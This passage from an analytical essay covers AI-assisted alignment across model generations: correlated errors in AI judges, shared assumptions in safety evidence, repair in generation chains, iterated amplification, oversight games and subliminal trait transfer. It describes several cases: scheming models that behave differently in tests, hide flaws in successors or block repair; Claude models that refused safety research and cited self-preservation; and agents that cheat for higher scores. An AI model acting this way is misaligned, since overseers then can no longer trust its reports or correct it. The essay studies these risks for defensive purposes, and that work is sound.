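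More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested nine AI judges and found that each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. It also found that in weak-to-strong training, students improved more when they differed more from their teachers.

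Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For models within Google's Gemini family it was 0.40. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel of n is worth, if the errors of every pair have correlation ρ:

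effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.42, five judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, nine to 2.1, and an unlimited number to only 2.4. That limit is within the range that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found, which was 2.3 to 3.1 depending on the data. Going beyond five judges added very little, and no way of weighting their votes made up for the correlation.

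None of these tests involved judging alignment research, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. An average correlation is also a poor guide to rare disasters. In the example with five reviewers, the correlation between any two reviewers' mistakes is only about 0.18, yet all five miss the same flaw 2,000 times as often as independent reviewers would.

### Ten reassuring papers

An overall safety assessment has to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is very low. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they are all much weaker evidence than they seem.

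Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each paper has a 90% chance of being reassuring if the agent is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming, so a reassuring paper divides the odds of scheming by three. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring papers divide the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the probability of scheming falls to about 4 in a million.

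Now suppose all ten papers depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper has a 0.9 probability of being reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. After n reassuring papers,

odds of scheming = 1/4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ)

With ten papers, this gives a probability of 2.4%, almost 6,000 times the earlier figure. The second term shrinks quickly as papers accumulate, but the 0.1 stays the same, because the developer cannot learn from papers of this kind whether the assumption is true. The last column of the table shows the result if half of the papers depend on one such assumption and half on another, unrelated one.

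| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if all papers are independent | If all share one assumption | If half depend on one assumption and half on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 4 in a million | 2.4% | 0.27% |
| 20 | 7 in 100 billion | 2.4% | 0.25% |

Going from ten papers to twenty has almost no effect on the risk of scheming if they all share an assumption. Basing half of them on a different assumption reduces the risk about ninefold. Testing the original assumption could reduce it just as much. If a good experiment lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.25% without any further papers.

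In practice, the developer won't have a list of the assumptions that the checks share. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be correlated because the agents share training data and often weights, human reviewers share biases, and the whole field shares concepts and methods. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are obviously not independent, but other dependencies will be harder to see.

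Even checking every pair of papers might not reveal dependencies among the tests. Suppose three tests each miss a problem half the time, and the third misses it exactly when the first two agree. Any two of these tests are statistically independent, but all three miss the problem a quarter of the time, twice as often as three fully independent tests would.

The connections can also change from one generation to the next. Many papers might assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training. This could be true of every model researchers have tested, but if Agent N+1 learns to do this, all of those papers will become unreliable at the same time.

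### Why a search finds the shared flaw

The 2% in the five-reviewer example is the share of ordinary flaws that none of the reviewers can see. It stops being a good estimate once something searches for work that will pass review. Suppose an assistant produces 200 flawed versions of a proposal, and each has a separate 2% chance of falling in the blind spot. There is then a 98% chance that at least one gets past all five reviewers. If the reviewers were fully independent, the chance would be only 0.2%.

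Optimising work to pass review can exploit a blind spot in the reviewers even if the assistant doesn't want to deceive anyone. But an adversary that understands the reviewers would need far fewer attempts, since it could target the blind spot directly. Most of the work that passed review would then contain flaws that almost never occur in ordinary research.

The calculation for the ten papers has a similar weakness, because it treated the assumption as equally likely to be false whether or not the agent is scheming. But if the assumption concerns how the agent behaves in tests, a scheming agent might be able to make it false by behaving differently outside them. If such an agent could do this nine times out of ten, the ten reassuring papers would lower the probability of scheming only from 20% to about 18%.

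The developer therefore has to estimate how often the assumption would fail if the agent stood to gain from the failure. Data from honest models can't provide this estimate. Researchers could train a model to deceive them and see whether several methods fail on it together, though a more capable agent might find a shared weakness that their model didn't.

### Ways to make the checks more independent

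A developer could choose reviewers that are less alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) than models within either group shared with each other. Mixing the two groups therefore added independent evidence, though it didn't always make the majority vote more accurate. This trade-off matters for alignment research because a weaker reviewer may catch mistakes that the stronger ones share but not understand the most difficult work. Having a second assistant repeat the research, as in the two-compiler check, has the same limitation.

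The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a way to combine several models with a mathematical safety guarantee. If most of the models are good, the combination is safe to a degree that depends only on how much the good models overlap, even if an adversary controls the rest. The speaker has no answer for how developers would get the good models. The guarantee does not apply if most of the models share a flaw.

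Using different methods may help more than using different reviewers. Separate lines of evidence could come from how the agent behaves, what happens inside its network, and experiments on how its training produces particular motives. But these might still share a hidden assumption, such as that the agent doesn't act differently when it recognises a test. Some methods are also hard to combine. Dung and Mai point out that debate assumes a model gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas developers today mostly add alignment after pretraining. They suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case the ones in use stop working.

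Formal proof avoids many of the errors that reviewers share, because a simple program can check every step without judging whether the argument seems convincing. For example, a developer might prove that the software around an agent records every message the agent sends, which would remove one source of error from the safety assessment. But honesty does not yet have a definition exact enough for such a proof, and Dung and Mai warn that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude every catastrophe. A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as described.

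For evidence that remains uncertain, Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed for safety cases in 2020. Such a network is a diagram of claims and evidence, with arrows showing what depends on what and a probability for each connection. For the ten papers, the network would have one node for whether the agent is scheming, one for whether the assumption is true, and arrows from both to every paper. A computer could then calculate the 2.4%, and reviewers could see which number mattered most.

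Drawing the diagram and choosing the numbers are difficult. Changing the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 30% would raise the answer from 2.4% to 7%, and experts might easily disagree by that much. If nobody thought to include the assumption, the network would return 4 in a million, and the diagram would appear to support that answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well AI agents predict groups of related events, which would at least show whether agents can combine this kind of evidence when the right answer is known.

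A developer could also reduce the amount of evidence people have to check, since they might manage to check five papers carefully even if they couldn't check 5,000. If an agent selected the most important papers, people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would indicate a better summary.

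This score measures how faithful the summary is, not whether the research is right. If all 5,000 papers depend on a false assumption, a summary that repeats their conclusions will score very well. Human readers would be more likely to notice the assumption in five papers, if the agent states it. Developers could reward the agent for stating assumptions by also asking the second agent to predict which of the original conclusions would change if a particular assumption were false. They would still have to think of the assumption, or get an agent to suggest it.

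## Passing alignment from one generation of models to the next

A safety assessment covers one new model, but bootstrapping needs a series of models. A flaw in Agent 4 can reach Agent 5 through the research Agent 4 does, the training data it writes and the tests it designs. Some of this inheritance already happens unplanned. *Supervising AIs improving AIs*, a research agenda about such sequences, says GPT-4 probably learned partly from text that its predecessor had written. It warns that repeating the process could amplify the first model's problems, or leave people with less understanding and control of later models. Bootstrapping depends on errors shrinking from one round to the next.

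### Chains with and without repair

In the simplest model, each step from one generation to the next has the same chance of losing alignment, and lost alignment is never recovered. If that chance is 5%, alignment has a 60% chance of surviving ten steps (0.95¹⁰) and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.5 by eleven weeks, and at that pace ten steps would take about two years. For alignment to have a 90% chance of surviving twenty steps, developers would have to reduce the chance of loss to about 0.5% per step.

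The loss rate could also change from step to step. If the assistants' research halved it at every step, about 90% of chains would stay intact however long they ran. If it grew by a quarter at every step, because each model was harder to check than the last, only 15% would stay intact through the first ten steps.

Developers might also notice a misaligned model and replace it with an aligned one. If d is the chance that an aligned model has a misaligned successor, r the chance that a misaligned model has an aligned one, and mₙ the misaligned share of chains after n steps, then

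mₙ₊₁ = mₙ(1 − r) + (1 − mₙ)d

The share of misaligned chains settles at d/(d + r), where d is the loss rate and r is the fraction of misaligned cases corrected at each step. With d = 5% and r = 50%, it settles near 9% in about five steps. The starting point doesn't affect the long-run share, which would fall to 9% even if the first model were misaligned in half of all chains. This is a good argument for starting with fragile methods if repair works.

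However, 9% is only the share of chains that are misaligned at any one time. Over twenty steps, 64% of chains will contain a misaligned model, with or without repair. Repair is therefore useful only if the misaligned model does nothing irreversible before developers replace it.

The security objection is, in effect, that repair stops once a misaligned model does the repairing. A scheming model could report that its equally flawed successor is fine, so r would drop to zero in the chains that need repair. The last column of the table assumes that each step has a 4% chance of an ordinary failure, which developers have a 50% chance of correcting at each later step, and a 1% chance of producing a model that prevents all later repair.

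| Steps | Misaligned share with no repair | With half of cases repaired at each step | With repair, but a 1% chance per step of a model that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 16% |
| 20 | 64% | 9% | 24% |
| 50 | 92% | 9% | 44% |

Correcting every ordinary failure at the next step would lower the twenty-step figure only from 24% to 21%. Eliminating the models that block repair would lower it to 7%. This somewhat supports the plan's assumption that Agent 0 may occasionally hack its rewards but must not be scheming.

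A model can also prevent repair unintentionally. If an honest model can't detect a flaw, and neither can its human reviewers because their errors are correlated with the model's, every successor may keep it.

### Amplify, then imitate

Christiano's main proposal for keeping r high and d low was iterated amplification, part of the same line of work as his reliability amplification.

1. Developers start with a weak agent they can trust, such as a model that imitates a person thinking for a short time.
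2. They amplify it by having many copies divide up a hard question and combine their answers. The group can do more than any one copy, but it is slow and expensive.
3. They train a new model to imitate the group. If this works, the new model is roughly as capable as the group and much faster.
4. They form the next group from copies of the new model, and repeat.

Christiano offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model for this. Its search finds better moves than its network would choose alone, the network learns to predict those moves, and the next search uses the improved network.

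Christiano argues that the first agent only has to be roughly corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and helps people notice its flaws. An agent that wants its overseers to stay in control will also want its successor to leave them in control, so it should look for anything in the successor that would undermine their control. He concludes that a roughly corrigible system will tend to make its successors more corrigible, and that small errors will shrink.

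The claim is easier to examine with a formula. Let xₙ be how far generation n falls short of full corrigibility, k the fraction of that shortfall its successor inherits, and e the new error that each round of training adds:

xₙ₊₁ = kxₙ + e

If k is 0.5, the shortfall levels off at twice the error from a single round. If k is 1.1, a chain that starts with no shortfall reaches 57 times that error after twenty rounds, and the shortfall keeps growing faster. Christiano is in effect claiming that k is below 1 for any system that starts close enough to corrigible.

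Nobody has measured k for AI systems that help to train one another. In the British sabotage tests, two Claude models refused some safety research, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation can be valid. An assistant with that view might well pass on a stronger version of it if it designed its successor's training. But people can overrule an open refusal, which is roughly what corrigibility is supposed to allow.

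Corrigibility also makes an agent want to find its successor's flaws, but doesn't make it able to find them. A corrigible agent that overlooks a flaw may pass it on in full.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In a written exchange, Yudkowsky told Christiano that he didn't understand how amplification could preserve alignment at all. He pointed out that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Good people could carry out the individual operations of a computer without knowing what program it was running, and their goodness would not affect the result. Christiano's group might consist of agents that each work for a day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole problem. No member could then object to a plan that only the group as a whole understood.

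Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. But he thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures and doesn't appear just because agents work together. He aims to build weak agents that don't optimise for anything harmful, combine them without adding any harmful optimisation, and repeat. He conceded that even aligned agents could together carry out a misaligned search, and that this would put developers "back to square one".

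Yudkowsky also doubted that such a group could do difficult work. He asked how agents that each have one day, enough time to learn algebra, could invent a method of training neural networks that requires calculus, unless they were running a more intelligent program they didn't understand. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far intellectual work can be divided into pieces, and hoped to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks.

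They disagreed about AlphaGo for a similar reason. Yudkowsky attributed its success to the rules of Go, which provide an exact and independent measure of who won. Without that measure, a network trained on its own longer deliberations would have only its own evaluations to show whether it was improving. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

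The third step, training by imitation, interested Yudkowsky most. Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would have exactly that person's properties, with nothing harmful added. But Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone perfectly takes more ability than matching their results. People are far more intelligent than pocket calculators, for example, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate a person that well might already be a dangerous superintelligence, and a weaker AI would imitate the person imperfectly, which could add something harmful.

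Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He planned to have a more capable overseer, the amplified group, examine the new model's internal reasoning for harmful side effects. Developers would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly, or try to prove that none exist. He called both problems hard and said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. An imperfect model might make many mistakes, but he hoped to ensure that being much less intelligent than intended wouldn't make it misaligned.

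They also discussed how much the scheme would slow an AI down. One early version compared the predictions of a million different AIs, in the hope that at least one was honest. Yudkowsky thought a million-fold slowdown would make it useless in competition with other developers. Christiano agreed, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. By then he had become pessimistic about that version and was working on others.

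Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce an aligned, powerful AI unless developers already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real but replied that most of them also applied to the alternatives.

This exchange has become more relevant now that companies run teams of agents. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude share findings on a forum, much like Christiano's second step. But his defence depends on the third step adding no harmful optimisation, and companies train their research agents partly by rewarding results. That kind of training has repeatedly produced reward hacking, so even if Christiano's argument is correct, it offers little reassurance about today's models.

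### Weaker overseers and the best number of steps

The plan relies on small steps in ability between generations. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested when small steps help. They had language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to oversee another, the Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. There were four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
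- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers and has to choose the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the result.

Engels and colleagues gave every model an Elo rating, of the kind used in chess, for each role. A player with a 400-point lead wins about ten times out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from the Chatbot Arena website.

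The effect of capability differed greatly between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis did not. In Mafia, both roles improved with capability, but detection improved faster than deception. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra capability than inspectors did, because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, though not one that was better hidden.

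The researchers used these trends to estimate how often a sequence of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and the sequence succeeds only if every step does. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge in Debate who guesses is right half the time, so that result is less impressive than it looks.

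Their formula for each step is the usual Elo one. If the Guard's rating in the game is G and the Houdini's is H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The table applies it to an invented case with a total gap of 800 points, in which ability raises both ratings equally. A Guard would lead a Houdini of the same general ability by 800 points in the middle column and have no lead in the last.

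| Number of steps | Whole sequence succeeds if the Guard has an 800-point lead at equal ability | If the Guard has no lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 78% | about 1 in 12 million |

Small steps help a great deal in the first case, but after about five steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of narrower gaps. In the second case, small steps only make things worse, because even a Guard as capable as its opponent would lose half the time. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern. In some of their calculations, several steps raised the Guard's chance of success from about 5% to about 95%, but if the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step for large gaps.

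Making each model only slightly more capable than the last is therefore not enough to make the sequence safe. Developers also need oversight methods that give the overseer a clear advantage over an equally capable opponent. Access to the new model's internals, or the ability to run it thousands of times in tests, might provide that advantage.

The success rates are a poor forecast of how well bootstrapping would work. The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the rest, and they created deception by telling models to deceive. The models are also old now, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. More importantly, every stronger model in the games was an opponent. If only one new model in 20 worked against its overseer, and the overseer missed nine out of ten of those, the loss would be 4.5% per step, close to the figure in the simple chain. On the other hand, catching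 a misaligned model does not produce an aligned one, so even perfect oversight might only show developers that they have to stop.

Engels and colleagues also propose measuring a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half, assuming any failure is permanent. With a 5% chance of failure every eleven weeks, the half-life would be just under three years.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

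Some traits may pass between models in data that looks harmless, so an overseer could miss them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an example, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and trained a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's, although the training data never mentioned animals.

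Cloud and colleagues found that this also worked with a misaligned teacher, but not when teacher and student came from different base models. A successor with its own pretraining should therefore be fairly safe from inheriting traits this way, but a new version built on the same base might not be. In Anthropic's study, Claude Sonnet 5's training examples for an early Opus 4.8 could carry such traits if the two models were closely enough related.

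The effect now looks more fragile than it did at first. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models of four and seven billion parameters. LoRA saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original network unchanged. The effect depended heavily on the size of the addition, called its rank. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 10.3% after training at rank 512. With full training, which adjusts the whole network, the effect disappeared.

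It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that gives a model its identity. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour, which is good news for developers who train the whole network. But a trait that appears under one prompt and vanishes under another is easy to miss in testing, and a tester who used the Qwen prompt would have found nothing wrong. The researchers worry that someone could hide a behaviour in training data this way. They also couldn't explain the original results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it adjusts models for customers.

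Another follow-up, by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), suggests a possible defence. They traced the effect to the places in the data where the teacher and student would have predicted different numbers, and the effect disappeared when they excluded those places from training. A developer could do something similar with data from an assistant, but in useful data those differences may contain much of what the student is supposed to learn.

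All of this concerns a teacher that isn't trying to influence its student. Preferences for animals are also easy to measure, and it would be harder to notice that a successor had inherited a slight tendency to overrate weak evidence.

### Models that rewrite their own principles

A successor could also inherit its values from a document. Companies write principles for their models and train the models on them, and an assistant might one day revise those principles for the next generation. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* on an experiment in which AI models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest and protect people from harm more diligently. They also gave the wellbeing of users and society more weight than that of the company that created them.

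Naam calls the result surprisingly positive, and it counts against the fear that a model would start removing its restrictions as soon as it had the chance. It is weaker evidence about how the model would act, because models have read a great deal about how AI ought to behave and have learned to write what people approve of. A scheming model would also have good reason to add a rule about honesty.

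Many people would welcome the change in whose interests come first, and a company might have asked for it. But if the company hadn't asked, the model would have changed whom its successor answers to on its own initiative, and the next generation might go further. A corrigible assistant would propose such a change and leave the decision to people.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) examined what happens when models repeatedly revise their own instructions. One prompt in the study lists fairly conventional principles, such as honesty about uncertainty and respect for people's autonomy. When asked to improve its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o never settled on a version. The length stabilised at 200 to 300 words, but the model kept replacing terms and adding special cases, even when nothing had gone wrong. The typical vocabulary overlap between consecutive versions was between 0.43 and 0.55, where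 1 means identical vocabulary. If both versions had the same number of distinct words, each revision replaced roughly 30 to 40% of those words.

New wording can express the same values, so this doesn't show that the model's principles drifted, but it does make drift harder to notice. A reviewer can easily approve one changed sentence, but after ten complete rewrites she would have to judge whether the latest version still means the same thing as the original. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might stop rewriting when no more changes are needed.

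### When people could hand over

At some point, developers may stop checking each new generation of models themselves. Carlsmith distinguishes this hand-off from having a first AI assistant for alignment research. Such an assistant may do the research as well as the best human experts while its safety still depends partly on people supervising and evaluating it. In principle, this could remain true even of assistants far better than any human researcher.

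Carlsmith also suggests that a fully automated research process could run ahead without waiting for people to approve every result. People would evaluate its work and intervene only when they found a problem. How large a role they should keep is then a practical question, since each extra check may make the research somewhat safer but slow it down relative to competitors who skip the check.

In the repair model, people who supervise this way still contribute to r, as long as they can recognise a problem before the next generation builds on it. After hand-off, r depends entirely on the AI systems. If one of them is misaligned and hides it, nobody outside the chain is left to correct it.

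Clymer would defer to assistants that are about as earnest as people and remain so as the work gets harder. The evidence that current assistants are earnest is mixed. Agents drop some claims that their results don't support, but they also cheat for a better score. The rules that models write for themselves don't establish whether they are earnest, because an assistant can endorse honesty in a document and still exaggerate its findings.

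There is hardly any evidence on whether assistants would stay earnest. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 covered a single step, Engels and colleagues calculated the later steps from single games, and no experiment has followed real alignment methods through several generations of increasingly capable models. A developer who handed over now would be assuming that errors shrink from one generation to the next without having seen it happen.

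Clymer's idea of having assistants monitor one another would help if the monitors didn't share the same flaw, and more if a misaligned model couldn't switch them off. In the simple chain with a 5% loss rate, an outside check that corrected only 10% of misaligned cases at each step would reduce the misaligned share after twenty steps from 64% to 32%. The check could come from human researchers, another company's assistant, or an older model that developers have kept. Later generations can't have corrupted an older model, but it falls further behind them with every step, and a wide gap in ability made oversight fail in most of the games.

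Before relying on models to align their successors, developers could test the process on a series of small models. They could deliberately misalign one model and let it help train and assess its successor. In a second series, they could do the same but have people or an older model check the work. By counting how many generations passed before the flaw disappeared or became permanent, they could estimate r with and without outside help. They could then repeat the experiment with more capable models to see whether repair gets easier or harder.
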